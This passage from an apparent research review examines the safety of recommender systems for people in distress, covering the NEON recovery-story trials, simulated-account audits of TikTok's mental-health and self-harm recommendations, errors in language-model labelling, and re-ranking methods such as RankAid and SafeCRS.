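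The precision scores, 0.26 and 0.18, are much lower than those percentages, probably because the calculation treated unrated stories as irrelevant and few people had rated ten stories. Precision would then mostly reflect how many stories people rated, which would explain why all three algorithms scored almost the same. The low scores can't mean that most recommendations lowered hope.

Average error has a different weakness, since it can hide a few very bad recommendations. Imagine two algorithms that each make 100 predictions. One is wrong by 0.65 every time. The other is wrong by 0.60 on 98 predictions, but twice it predicts "much more hopeful" for a story that leaves the user less hopeful, an error of 3. Its average error is

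(98 × 0.60 + 2 × 3) / 100 = 0.648

so it looks marginally better. Squaring the errors before averaging and then taking the square root gives 0.65 for the steady algorithm and 0.73 for the other. The NEON researchers considered this second measure but chose average error because they did not want occasional large mistakes to dominate. That makes sense for judging overall usefulness. For safety, the large mistakes are the ones to look for, particularly when the software predicted that the story would help.

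The simplest safety measure is how often a story lowered hope, which happened in 202 of the ratings in NEON (8.8%) and 206 in NEON-O (10.9%). These figures include stories that participants reached by any route. The website logged both the route and the rating, so the team could work out whether recommended stories lowered hope less often than random ones. That comparison would be a better indicator of NarraGive's safety than any measure in the table.

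Even this figure would not show how bad the reactions were. The scale has two answers for feeling better and only one for feeling worse, so mild disappointment and despair get the same score.

### Did access to the stories help?

In both trials, the team randomly assigned participants to get access either immediately or after a year. The main outcome was quality of life after a year, on a scale from 1 to 7.

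*Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of online recorded recovery narratives* (Slade, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues, 2024) reports no significant benefit for people with experience of psychosis. The group with immediate access scored 0.07 points higher on quality of life (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.21). Hope, the rating that counted most in NarraGive, did not improve either. In NEON-O, the difference in quality of life was 0.13 points (0.01 to 0.26). This was statistically significant, but about half of the 0.25 points that the team had set as the smallest important improvement in the NEON trial.

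The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the two results are compatible with the same small effect. Participants used the service little. Those with immediate access who opened any stories requested a median of four in NEON and three in NEON-O. In NEON, 18% of those with immediate access never saw a story, and some participants told interviewers that they had registered to collect the payment vouchers. In the control group, 43% read or watched recovery stories elsewhere.

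Neither trial can show whether NarraGive helped, because people with immediate access got the stories, the recommender, the warnings and the blocking controls together, and the control group got none of them. NEON-O's benefit might have come from the stories alone, and a poor recommender might have reduced it. Both groups could use the "I'm upset" page, so the comparison doesn't measure its value. Researchers could isolate the recommender's effect by randomly assigning users to matched or random stories while keeping the safeguards the same. They could test the warnings by randomising whether users see them, although an ethics committee might reasonably want users to keep the option of blocking topics.

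People in NEON who had rated at least one story "much more hopeful" ended the year 0.34 points above the control group. This is possible support for better matching, which Slade and colleagues rightly present only as a hypothesis for future research. People who were already recovering may have found it easier to feel hopeful, and the analysis compared people who gave that rating with the whole control group, not just with those who would have reacted in the same way.

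### Monitoring harm

The trials monitored only serious adverse events, such as death, a threat to life or admission to hospital. In NEON there were 116 in the control group and 107 in the group with immediate access. The chief investigator judged that none was related to the stories or the trial.

This suggests that the stories did not often cause severe harm. The comparison between groups is more convincing than the judgement about causes, because someone who despaired after reading a story and entered hospital weeks later might never have connected the two. The counts are rough, though, because 213 of the 223 events came from a questionnaire at the end of the year that asked about hospital stays, and the team could not rule out counting some twice. Nearly a quarter of participants did not complete the quality-of-life questions at that point, so many of their hospital stays may be missing.

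The investigators found no related serious events among the 304 people who had immediate access and opened at least one story. Even if they detected every serious event and judged its cause correctly, the true rate could still be about 1%. Most of these people saw only a few stories, so the risk could be higher for someone who used the service every week.

Recording only serious events leaves a larger gap. According to the protocol, routine monitoring of lesser harms would have been intrusive because participants had no regular contact with staff. Yet the website already included a question about hope after every story. In the group with immediate access, 178 of 2,028 answers were "less hopeful than before". The protocol lists feeling more pessimistic as an expected adverse event, and the information sheet warned participants about it, but the researchers monitored such reactions only if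 they led to a serious event. Slade and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot draw a definite conclusion about safety because they monitored only serious events.

People gave no hope rating for 38% of the stories they requested, and some of them may have left because they were upset. A service could use its existing logs to count, for each story, how often users block it partway through, click "I'm upset" or leave through the exit button while it is on the screen. When someone answers "less hopeful", the service could ask how bad they feel and immediately offer the help page. Several such signals about the same story would be a good reason for someone on the team to reread it.

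## Auditing a live feed with simulated accounts

The NEON team could log every story its users opened and ask how it had left them feeling. Outsiders who want to know what TikTok shows people in distress have no such records. Most of them create simulated accounts, which imitate a type of user, and record what the platform recommends. (Researchers also call these accounts sock puppets.)

### How an audit works

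The auditor first has to define harm, since the definition decides what gets counted. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) used 13 categories from TikTok's own guidelines, including self-harm, gambling and sexually suggestive content. Molly Rose Foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* (2025) also counted videos expressing intense hopelessness, because a long run of them may be harmful even if one is not. The second definition will give a higher count for the same feed.

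The auditor then designs user types, which usually differ in age, country or behaviour, and gives each account its own device or browser profile. Location needs particular care. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, routed each account's traffic through the target country because TikTok's recommendations depend on the IP address, not the region in the profile. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, found that some of their rented servers were not in the country the provider had stated.

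Accounts should differ in only one behaviour at a time. Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes a good way to do this. A researcher registered an account in France with an age of 13, then watched sad videos twice and skipped the rest. The team replayed parts of that watch history on new accounts, watching each video for the same length of time. After a 30-minute wait, it collected at least 201 recommendations from each account without sending TikTok any further signals, so the measurement did not change the feed. Replaying the history let the team vary the proportion of sad videos and compare the results with those from accounts that had watched only harmless ones.

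One control account is not enough, because feeds differ by chance. When Mosnar and colleagues ran two accounts that did the same things, the average hashtag overlap between the two accounts' videos was only 10%, compared with about 20% among videos within a single account's feed.

### What other kinds of data show

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated accounts | How the feed changes when one behaviour changes | How many people behave that way, or how they feel |
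| Data donated by users | What real people saw and watched | What they would have seen if they had acted differently |
| Patient surveys | What patients remember and how they think it affected them | Videos they forgot, or why the platform chose them |
| Internal logs | What the platform showed every user, and the results of its own experiments | Diagnoses and later illness, unless someone links health records |

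Simulated accounts are also simpler than people. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors, points out that its accounts were new and had a single interest each, whereas real adolescents have several interests and a long history on the platform. Data donated by real users avoid this problem, but people who donate may differ from those who refuse.

Researchers can survey patients directly. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 78 TikTok users at an Italian centre for children and adolescents with eating disorders. It found that 43% said TikTok had shown them unsolicited content presenting eating disorders as a lifestyle choice, and 59% said content on TikTok had lowered their self-esteem. A simulated account could not supply the second figure, but the survey answers depend on the patients' memory and on their own judgement of what lowered their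 self-esteem.

Internal logs would answer the most questions, but outsiders seldom get them, whatever rights the law gives researchers.

### The January 2026 audit of TikTok

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* reports the audit most relevant to people in distress. From 1 to 7 January 2026, the researchers ran 30 new accounts with US IP addresses, five in each of six conditions. On the first day, half the accounts searched for "I feel depressed and lonely" and "why do I feel so lonely and empty?" The other half searched for "depression help" and "mental health advice". Each account watched seven videos per search, for 10 to 15 seconds each.

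Every account then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, classified each video as about mental health or not, based on a screenshot. Engaged accounts watched mental health videos for about 32 seconds and left the others after about seven. Avoidant accounts did the reverse, and passive accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds. No account liked or followed anything.

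TikTok suspended one account partway through. The remaining data consisted of 8,727 videos, apparently including about 400 from the searches. The language model later labelled the mental health videos as potentially supportive or potentially harmful.

| Behaviour | First-day search | Share about mental health | Share potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Distress | 45.3% | 27.2% |
| Engaged | Help | 45.4% | 17.8% |
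| Passive | Distress | 20.2% | 18.9% |
| Passive | Help | 16.3% | 13.0% |
| Avoidant | Distress | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Avoidant | Help | 10.9% | 8.8% |

Out of 40 videos a day, engaged accounts saw about 18 on mental health, passive accounts saw six to eight, and avoidant accounts saw four or five. All the accounts began with similar numbers. For passive and avoidant accounts, the number dropped sharply on the second day and then levelled off, while for engaged accounts it kept rising for several days.

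"Potentially harmful" is a broad label here. Its largest categories were self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity", meaning videos that dismiss clinical distress with cheerful slogans. It also includes suicide and self-harm content, which makes up only part of the 27%.

The effect of watching is the best-supported result. There were only five accounts per condition, and the appendix counts each account's seven days as separate observations, although each day's feed depends on the day before. Even if we cautiously treat each account's week as one observation, the gap between engaged and avoidant accounts that searched for distress is about four times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). By the same method, the gap in harmful videos between engaged accounts that searched for distress and those that searched for help is only 1.6 times its standard error. Treating the days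 as independent gives 4.3, and the true figure lies between the two.

### Why searching for help did not remove harmful videos

The researchers suggest that searches for help and searches about distress are close together in the system's embeddings, so both lead to the same pool of mental health videos. A search for help would start the account nearer to advice and coping strategies, which could explain why engaged accounts that began this way received more supportive videos than harmful ones. Engaged accounts that began with a search about distress received more harmful videos than supportive ones.

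The audit's design offers a simpler explanation for why harmful videos persisted. Once the searches were over, engaged accounts watched every mental health video for the same length of time, whether it was supportive or harmful. TikTok received 14 short views that hinted at a wish for help and then, starting the same day, seven days of viewing that suggested interest in any video on the subject. An account that lingered on supportive videos and skipped harmful ones would be a fairer test of whether TikTok can separate them.

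The evidence for the change in mix is also seriously inconsistent. The paper's appendix gives harmful shares of 41.9% after distress searches and 42.9% after help searches for the recommended feed without search results. Leaving out search results can't explain the difference from the table's 27.2% and 17.8%, because they made up only about two videos per session. The higher figures would mean that almost every mental health video was harmful and that searching for help made no difference, while the lower ones would mean that accounts that searched for help saw about a third fewer harmful videos.

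The researchers also conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed, since mental health videos never disappeared from the avoidant and passive feeds. But all 30 accounts made a search, so the audit can't establish how many of these videos TikTok would have shown without one.

Saffari and Pierri did record feeds before searching, and found that the feeds returned to roughly their earlier state afterwards. Their accounts searched for subjects such as restrictive diets, gambling and blood, but not for depression or self-harm. The accounts also paused for only half a second to a second between scrolls, so TikTok had almost no watch time to learn from. Both results may be correct for the behaviour each team simulated.

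### How labelling errors distort the results

A person checked the language model's labels on 100 randomly chosen videos. For harmful content, its F1 score was 64.5%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged videos that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful videos that the software flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ten correct flags and 11 mistakes produce this score, no matter how many of the mistakes are false alarms and how many are missed videos. The paper does not report that split for harmful content, so the table shows three possible splits in a sample of 100.

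| Correct flags | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Recall | Measured rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 0 | 48% | 100% | 21% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 67% | 63% | 15% | 16% |
| 10 | 0 | 11 | 100% | 48% | 10% | 21% |

All three have an F1 of 64.5%, but the true rate could be about half the measured one or about twice as high.

For the simpler question of whether a video was about mental health, the paper reports recall of 100% and precision of 63%, so more than a third of the flagged videos were on other subjects. The likeliest counts are 12 correct flags and seven false alarms, which would mean that the software wrongly flagged about 8% of the 88 videos on other subjects. If it did so in every feed, the true share of mental health videos would be about 40% rather than 45% for the engaged accounts, and 4% rather than around 12% for the avoidant accounts, or fewer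 than two videos a day. False alarms therefore hardly affect the main finding, but they could account for most of the search's supposed lasting effect.

The researchers argue that comparisons between conditions should remain valid despite labelling errors if the error rates are similar. This is reasonable, but error rates may well depend on the kind of video. Suppose that 15% of videos in each of two feeds are truly harmful, and the software catches 65% of them in both. One feed contains many tearful confessions, and the software wrongly flags 15% of its harmless videos. The other has more calm advice, and the software wrongly flags 4%. The measured rates would be 22.5% and 13.2%, even though the feeds are equally harmful. That gap is about as wide as the one between the engaged accounts that searched for distress and those that searched for help.

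Saffari and Pierri found that such errors can reverse a ranking. Before correction, accounts simulating 40-year-olds were shown more harmful content in Italy than in France. After they adjusted for their software's known errors in each country, the figure was higher in France, at about 49%, than in Italy, at about 38%.

In the January audit, the labels also determined how the simulated accounts behaved. Engaged accounts lingered on videos that GPT-4o-mini labelled as about mental health, including those it labelled wrongly. This made TikTok more likely to recommend other videos of the kind that GPT-4o-mini mislabelled.

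### AutoLike: steering a feed automatically

Le and colleagues designed AutoLike to find out which actions steer a feed most efficiently towards a chosen kind of content. It scores each video from 0 to 1 for topic and for negative sentiment, then calculates a reward that rises as the video gets closer to a target:

reward = 1 − distance / √2

If the target is very sad videos about mental health, at (1, 1), a video that scores 0.8 for topic and 0.6 for sadness is 0.45 away and gets a reward of 0.68. The plan was to use reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, to choose between skipping, watching, liking, bookmarking and reposting.

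In the live test on TikTok, the software followed a fixed rule instead of this learning method, which would have needed thousands of videos for each topic. At 30 seconds per video, a thousand take more than eight hours, and TikTok sometimes blocked the accounts. The software liked a video if its confidence that the video matched the target was above a threshold and skipped it otherwise. It continued until it had seen at least 100 videos and had liked four of the last ten, then skipped 50 more. A control account scrolled past 200 videos without liking any.

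The account that liked pet videos received about three times as many of them as the control, and the one that liked sport videos received about twice as many. Liking sad videos on any subject made no clear difference. Accounts that liked sad videos on a particular topic received 1.5 to 2 times as much matching content as the control. For sad mental health videos, the ratio was 2 when the account stopped liking them and reached 3 by the end, although the account had skipped every video in between.

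Le and colleagues infer that TikTok's system responds to topic more than to sentiment. This would fit the January audit, where distress and help-seeking led to similar amounts of mental health content. But each experiment used only one account, so chance could explain the smaller differences. The software was also poor at recognising videos with some self-harm and eating disorder hashtags, the subjects auditors would most want to use it for.

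### Repeating older audits

Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to repeat two earlier audits of how TikTok personalises its feed. One team's published code was incomplete, and the link to the other team's code no longer worked. TikTok had also changed since those audits, with advertisements now making up about one item in four and livestreams one in 20. The page's underlying code changed several times during the study. TikTok banned five of the simulated accounts towards the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards.

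When Mosnar and colleagues ran the experiments in January and February 2025, several results differed from those of the earlier studies. Watch time now had the strongest effect on the feed, where previously it had been following a creator. The earlier studies had also found little extra effect from watching more than three quarters of a video, but Mosnar and colleagues found a strong effect when accounts watched a video four times.

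Some of this may reflect a fault in the method rather than a change at TikTok. When Mosnar and colleagues requested the data TikTok held on their accounts, the watch histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used the website instead of the phone app. An auditor who likes videos on the website may therefore not be testing the effect of likes. The January audit avoided this risk by relying on watch time, and AutoLike avoided it by using the app.

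The results also depended on how similarity was measured. Feeds in different countries had almost nothing in common on a strict measure of hashtag overlap, but were about 65% similar on a lenient one, compared with 80 to 90% for accounts in the same country. An audit's percentages are therefore best read as measurements of one version of the platform, taken on certain dates with one method.

### Whether children's accounts are safer

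Recent audits differ on whether TikTok shows children less harmful content than adults. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, 2025) compared accounts registered to 13- and 18-year-olds on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. The table shows its TikTok result alongside two others, all for accounts that only scrolled.

| Audit | Harmful share, age 13 | Harmful share, age 18 or 19 | Who or what labelled the videos |
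|---|---|---|---|
| Eltaher and colleagues | 7.8% | 5.7% | People |
| Xue and colleagues, Italy | 2.3% (median) | 3.4% (median) | GPT-4o, from descriptions only |
| Saffari and Pierri, France | 24.5% | 22.5% | Gemini, from text and images |
| Saffari and Pierri, Italy | 27.9% | 48.6% | Gemini, from text and images |
| Saffari and Pierri, Sweden | 23.7% | 38.4% | Gemini, from text and images |

Eltaher and colleagues conclude that younger users see more harmful videos and see them sooner. But they describe only one account, with 300 videos, for each combination of age and behaviour. The difference on TikTok is therefore about 23 videos against 17, which could easily be chance. The gap on YouTube was wider, at 15% against 8.2%, although the researchers chose the least restrictive parental settings for the child's account. Most of the harmful videos were of low severity, a category that included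 satire and jokes about sensitive subjects.

Xue and colleagues ran ten accounts for each age group and report minimal differences between the groups. But in a sample of 50 videos from each group, half of them from searches, the study's human reviewers judged 26 of the adults' videos harmful and only 15 of the children's. GPT-4o's labels had a precision of just 59%, so they may have been too inaccurate to reveal a difference.

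The two Italian audits used nearly the same categories, yet their rates for 13-year-olds differ twelvefold. The platform may have changed between the audits, but it is more likely that reading a description misses most of what the images show.

Saffari and Pierri also separated content that TikTok forbids for everyone from content it allows only for adults. In Sweden, adult-only content made up 8.6% of the 13-year-olds' feeds and 24.5% of the 40-year-olds', which is consistent with age restrictions working to some extent. Forbidden content was no less common in the 13-year-olds' feeds. When accounts searched for harm-related words, the age difference in adult-only content disappeared. On the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai, *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found that 6.11% of 186,727 videos were potentially harmful to teenagers, and that exposure did not depend mainly on who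 the user was.

### Self-harm audits and the platforms' replies

In Amnesty International's manual tests, three TikTok accounts registered to 13-year-olds in France received depressive content within an hour of scrolling. Within three to four hours, they received videos that romanticised suicide or showed young people saying they intended to end their lives. The testers rewatched every sad video, so the results show what TikTok can recommend to a child who does the same, but not what it recommends to children in general.

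The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, reports much higher rates. Its test accounts were registered as belonging to a 15-year-old girl and had already engaged with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. In May and June 2025, the charity rated 96% of 342 recommended TikTok videos and 97% of 300 Instagram Reels as likely to be harmful. It says it does not claim to represent a typical child. It had no control accounts, and its definition of harmful content included hopelessness, so the 96% is not comparable with the January audit's figures. A more telling finding is that both platforms let the accounts give positive feedback on posts about suicidal thoughts, and then promised to show more such posts for 30 days.

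Eating disorders have had less attention. They usually appear as one category among many, as in Saffari and Pierri's searches for restrictive diets and weight loss.

When Amnesty International wrote to TikTok in March 2025, the company listed well-being measures, most of which were already in place during the organisation's first audit in 2023. TikTok did not comment on the new findings before publication. However, Amnesty International quotes TikTok's 2024 risk assessment for the European Union, in which the company came close to conceding the auditors' main point by accepting that some kinds of content may cause harm when concentrated, even if they break no rule.

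A report by a former Meta employee, university researchers and campaign groups evaluated 47 of Instagram's 53 safety features for teenagers and found that only eight worked fully. Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts, according to Value The Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. Auditors can check some such controls independently. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) tests TikTok's "Not Interested" button in the phone app and cautions that a measurable change in the feed may still fall short of what users expect.

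### Exposure and injury

All these audits measure what a platform recommends, which is all a simulated account can measure. To show harm, researchers would also need to know that a person watched the content, that it distressed or influenced them, and that they would have been better off without it.

Real people also encounter such content. The Independent's *Half of girls exposed to harmful content online* (2025) reports on data that the Molly Rose Foundation collected from nearly 2,000 young people. In one week, half the girls had seen high-risk posts on subjects such as suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. In a French poll of 1,000 people aged 13 to 25 for Amnesty International, 58% said disturbing content affected them, for example by making them sad or lowering their self-esteem. These surveys cannot rule out that people who already feel low see more such content because they look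 for it.

The Molly Rose Foundation cites a figure with the same problem. Investigators recorded suicide-related internet use in 24% of suicides among people aged 10 to 19. The charity acknowledges that such material can protect people as well as harm them and that the strength of any causal link needs more research, but it cites a systematic review in which harmful effects predominated.

Courts and coroners examine individual cases. In 2022 an English coroner found that online content had contributed more than minimally to the death of Molly Russell, the 14-year-old after whom the charity is named. The finding rested on evidence about her life and what she had seen, which no audit collects. In France, families are suing TikTok, and prosecutors opened a criminal investigation on 4 November 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*. The allegations have not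 yet been proven.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by randomly assigning consenting users to their usual feed or to one with fewer such videos, then comparing the two groups' distress. The platforms could run this experiment at scale, since they already test feed changes on random groups of users.

### Auditing a clinical recommender

An auditor with access to a clinical service can audit it much more thoroughly than by sampling a feed from outside. Because the catalogue is closed, clinicians can label every item themselves instead of checking the software's labels on 100. They should record who each item is unsuitable for, such as bereaved patients or people with an eating disorder.

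For a recommender such as the painting system, the auditor can then inspect every possible list. With 2,368 paintings as starting points and 50 recommendations for each, there are 118,400 recommendations to check, which a computer can do in moments once the paintings are labelled. The overall percentage of unsuitable recommendations doesn't show how they are spread across the lists. If it is 1%, half the lists might contain one unsuitable work each, or one list in 20 might contain ten. The auditor should therefore report how many lists have an unsuitable work in the top three, ten and 50, and examine the worst lists individually.

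A service that learns from its users has too many possible histories to check them all. The auditor can instead run simulated patients on a private copy of the software. Useful cases for a story service like NEON would be:

- a new user with no ratings
- a user who has blocked stories about self-harm, for whom the correct number of such stories is zero by every route
- a user who has just rated two similar stories "less hopeful than before"
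- a user who stops halfway through a story about a death and returns the next day

For each case, the auditor runs the copy of the recommender twice from the same starting state, with the same random numbers, and changes one action in the second run. Any difference between the two lists of recommendations must come from that action. An auditor can't assume this on TikTok, where even identical accounts get different feeds. The auditor could also replay real patients' histories through the copy, with their consent, to learn how often the dangerous cases occur in practice.

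This would give an exact count of unsuitable recommendations, subject to the clinicians' labels, but it would measure only exposure. The service would need patients' own reports to learn which recommendations upset them, including items the clinicians had judged safe. It should also repeat the audit whenever the catalogue or the software changes, which would take little work once staff had labelled the new items.

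## Re-ranking to keep harmful items from users at risk

If an audit finds distressing items at the top of a recommender's list, the operator still has to choose a remedy. Several research groups have worked on re-ranking, which adjusts an existing recommender's scores before users see the list. An operator can add re-ranking without changing or retraining the underlying system.

### Remove, demote, promote or diversify

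The operator can remove risky items from the list, lower their scores, raise the scores of helpful items, or make the list more varied. Only removal guarantees that a risky item won't appear, and only if the software flags it.

SafeScreen, the video system for people with dementia, removes items outright. A language model first checks whether the request is sensitive. For a sensitive request, such as one for war scenes, a caregiver has to approve the search, and the software still checks for that person's triggers. The language model then turns the person's profile into five or six questions about each video, such as whether it contains sudden loud noises. A second component answers them using the soundtrack and frames taken every two seconds, and a single violation is enough to reject the video. By default, it checks only the first five minutes, so it would miss harmful content that appears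 later.

Zhao and colleagues tested SafeScreen with 90 requests from 30 invented patients. Its choices differed from YouTube's ranking in 80 to 93% of cases, but this does not show that they were safer. If every candidate video fails SafeScreen's checks, the person gets no video, which is tolerable for a single request but not for a feed that has to keep showing something.

Diversification needs no judgement about which items are harmful, so it can add harmful items as easily as remove them. *On the problem of recommendation for sensitive users and influential items* (De Biasio, Monaro and colleagues, 2023) tested diversification on the page preferences of 92,255 Facebook users. The researchers used personality scores to identify 5,904 "potentially aggressive" users and marked certain pages as controversial, including some about war games, alcoholic drinks and death metal bands. In top-ten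 lists from one ordinary recommender, controversial pages made up 10.1% of recommendations for these users and 8.3% for everyone else.

A standard diversification method never lowered the share of controversial pages in the lists for potentially aggressive users. These pages were a small minority in the lists, so diversifying a list added more of them. A rule that allowed at most two controversial pages in ten cut the share to 8.6%, and NDCG for these users fell only slightly, from 0.8547 to 0.8525.

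Diversification gave "potentially depressed" users more sports pages, which the researchers considered favourable, but it also gave everyone else more of them because the method treats all users alike. The study did not test whether death metal makes anyone aggressive or sports pages make anyone less depressed, so its results describe only the make-up of the lists.

### How RankAid combines a penalty and a boost

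RankAid, the method that Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues proposed in 2026 for people at risk of suicide, lowers the scores of risky items and raises those of helpful ones. An ordinary recommender first scores every item, and RankAid then recalculates each score:

RankAid(i, u) = max(0, rel(i, u) − α × v(u) × ρ(i) + β × v(u) × τ(i))

- rel(i, u) is relevance, the ordinary recommender's estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely user u is to choose item i.
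- v(u) is the user's vulnerability, from 0 (stable) to 1 (extreme crisis).
- ρ(i) is the item's risk, from 0 to 1.
- τ(i) is the item's benefit, from 0 to 1, meaning its potential to calm or comfort someone.
- α and β are weights that set the strength of the penalty and the boost.

The "max" keeps the score from falling below zero. For a user with a vulnerability of 0, the penalty and the boost are both zero, so the ordinary ranking doesn't change.

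Suppose a user is in extreme crisis, so v is 1, and both weights are at the paper's starting value of 0.2. A risky film has a relevance of 0.9, a risk of 0.8 and a benefit of 0.1. A helpful film has a relevance of 0.6, a risk of 0.1 and a benefit of 0.8.

Risky film: 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.76

Helpful film: 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.74

The risky film still comes first. Raising the risk weight α to 0.5 reverses the order:

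Risky film: 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.52

Helpful film: 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.71

With these two films, any α above about 0.23 would put the helpful film first for a user at full vulnerability. At an α of 0.5, the helpful film ranks first only when vulnerability exceeds 0.61, so a user the system rates at 0.6 would still see the risky film first.

Adding the two terms also lets benefit cancel risk. A film about surviving a suicide attempt might reasonably be rated 0.8 for both. With equal weights, its score would not change, however severe the crisis. Such a film might greatly comfort some people but could be the worst item in the catalogue for others. An operator who wants to exclude it needs a separate rule that no amount of benefit can override.

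### The film simulation

Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues tried the formula on MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of film ratings. They instructed a language model, Qwen 3.5, to act as a clinical psychologist and read each film's title, genres and synopsis. The model gave each film a risk value and a benefit value, and labelled 18% of the films harmful, 34% neutral and 48% therapeutic. The researchers then raised the vulnerability of all users from 0 to 1, with both weights at 0.2, and examined the top ten recommendations.

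| Vulnerability | NDCG | Harmful films in top ten | Therapeutic films in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.220 | 9.2% | 53.2% |
| 0.56 | 0.162 | 0.0% | 93.8% |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.0% | 97.0% |

Harmful exposure fell from 9.2% to zero, and NDCG fell from 0.220 to 0.150, a loss of about a third. The paper calls this decline slight and acceptable. It is not slight, though it may well be acceptable for someone in crisis.

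Most of the loss in accuracy probably comes from the boost. At a vulnerability of 0, the average top ten contained about one harmful film and five therapeutic ones. At 0.56 it contained more than nine therapeutic ones, so re-ranking had replaced about four films to remove one harmful film. A penalty alone might have achieved the same safety with a much smaller loss in accuracy, which an operator could check by setting β to zero.

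Weights of 0.2 cleared out the harmful films here but not in the invented example, probably because many of the nearly 3,900 films had similar relevance scores. A small penalty could therefore drop a film below hundreds of others. A service with only a few dozen stories has fewer with similar scores, and the same weights might leave a risky story in first place. Operators therefore can't copy the weights from one catalogue to another.

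The larger weakness is that the method and its evaluation both rely on labels from the same language model. If Qwen mistakenly labels a distressing film therapeutic, RankAid moves the film up the list and this counts as a success in the evaluation. The fall to zero shows that the formula works as intended if the labels are right, but not that the labels are right. The study also included no patients. The researchers represented vulnerability as a number, which they increased, and the ratings behind the NDCG figures came from ordinary film fans, so nobody knows whether people in crisis would watch the new recommendations or feel better for it.

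### Where the risk labels come from

Machine-made labels are attractive because they take little human work. NEON's researchers could label several hundred stories by hand, but nobody could label every video on YouTube that way. However, a synopsis used for labeling may leave out the scene that matters most, and language models made many mistakes when auditors used them to label TikTok videos.

Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, have the language model compare items instead of scoring them. They show it two items and ask which is more harmful, or whether neither is. An item gets a point each time the model picks it, and the software moves the items with the most points to the bottom of the list. It deletes nothing, because the researchers want to preserve free expression and a range of viewpoints.

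The researchers tested this on lists of 20 YouTube videos that people had labelled as harmful or harmless, using 100 lists for each proportion of harmful videos. The language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was given only text. It did best on most measures when it was first given a few examples of harmful content. The table shows how far down the list a viewer would get, on average, before reaching the first harmful video.

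| Harmful videos in a list of 20 | Original order | OpenAI's moderation tool | Language model with examples | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6th | 9th | 12th | 19th |
| 6 | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 15th |
| 10 | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd | 11th |

The language model clearly beat the moderation tool, but both were a long way from a perfect order. With six harmful videos in the list, a viewer would still reach one by about the fifth video. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now an old model, and a current one would presumably do better. (The paper also reports the share of harmless videos in the first five places, but those figures look wrong. For unsorted lists with 10% harmful videos it gives 70.5%, when a random order should give about 90%.)

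Another measure in the paper runs from 0 for the worst possible order to 1 for the best, with most of the weight on the first few places. On lists with six harmful videos, the original order scored 0.710, the moderation tool 0.760 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.864. Mistral 7B, an open model small enough for a clinic to run on its own server, scored 0.824. Llama 2, another open model, scored 0.742 at best, so the choice of model matters.

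Comparisons also take a lot of computation. A list of 20 items contains 190 pairs, and each pair is compared in both orders, which makes 380 comparisons. RankAid needs only one assessment per film, made in advance. Oak and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and they warn that a model's biases could push minority views down the list. Their definition of harm includes clickbait and videos of people playing games, and it is the same for every viewer, so the method as tested does nothing extra for someone in crisis.

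For well-known films, people have already done much of the labelling. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCRS*, used such labels to train a recommender that people talk to, which suggests films and games. IMDb's guide for parents grades each film from 0 (none) to 3 (severe) for sex, violence, profanity, drugs and frightening scenes. DoesTheDogDie, a site where volunteers record upsetting details, has tags for such things as animal deaths and needles. A language model infers from the conversation which of 20 sensitivities the user has, and each sensitivity has its own weights for the five grades:

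graded risk = (w₁s₁ + … + w₅s₅) / (3 × (w₁ + … + w₅))

final risk = max(graded risk, trigger)

Here s₁ to s₅ are the film's grades and w₁ to w₅ are the weights. The trigger is 1 if the film has a tag that matches the sensitivity, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a user is afraid of needles, and the weights for this fear are 2 for frightening scenes and 1 for drugs. A hospital comedy with a grade of 1 on both has a graded risk of (2 + 1) / 9, or 0.33, and might pass. But if volunteers have tagged it as having an injection scene, the trigger raises its final risk to 1, regardless of its other qualities.

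RankAid lacks this overriding rule. For games, though, Hao and colleagues use a softer version that multiplies the trigger by a number based on the age rating. A matching warning counts for 0.8 in a game rated for ages 17 and over but only 0.4 in one rated for ages ten and over. A user with a severe phobia might want the overriding rule to apply to both games.

Their training method reduced violations of users' sensitivities by up to 96.5% compared with the system that gave the best recommendations. As with RankAid, they evaluated the method with the same labels it used, although here viewers and a ratings board had supplied most of the information behind the labels. The conversations came from Reddit, and their writers did not confirm the sensitivities that the language model inferred.

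Labels made by people can also help show whether personalisation adds to the problem. Kovacs and colleagues have published datasets that combine users' preferences with content warnings, so researchers can measure whether learning from preferences leads a recommender to show more content that carries warnings.

### Recommending accounts to people with anorexia

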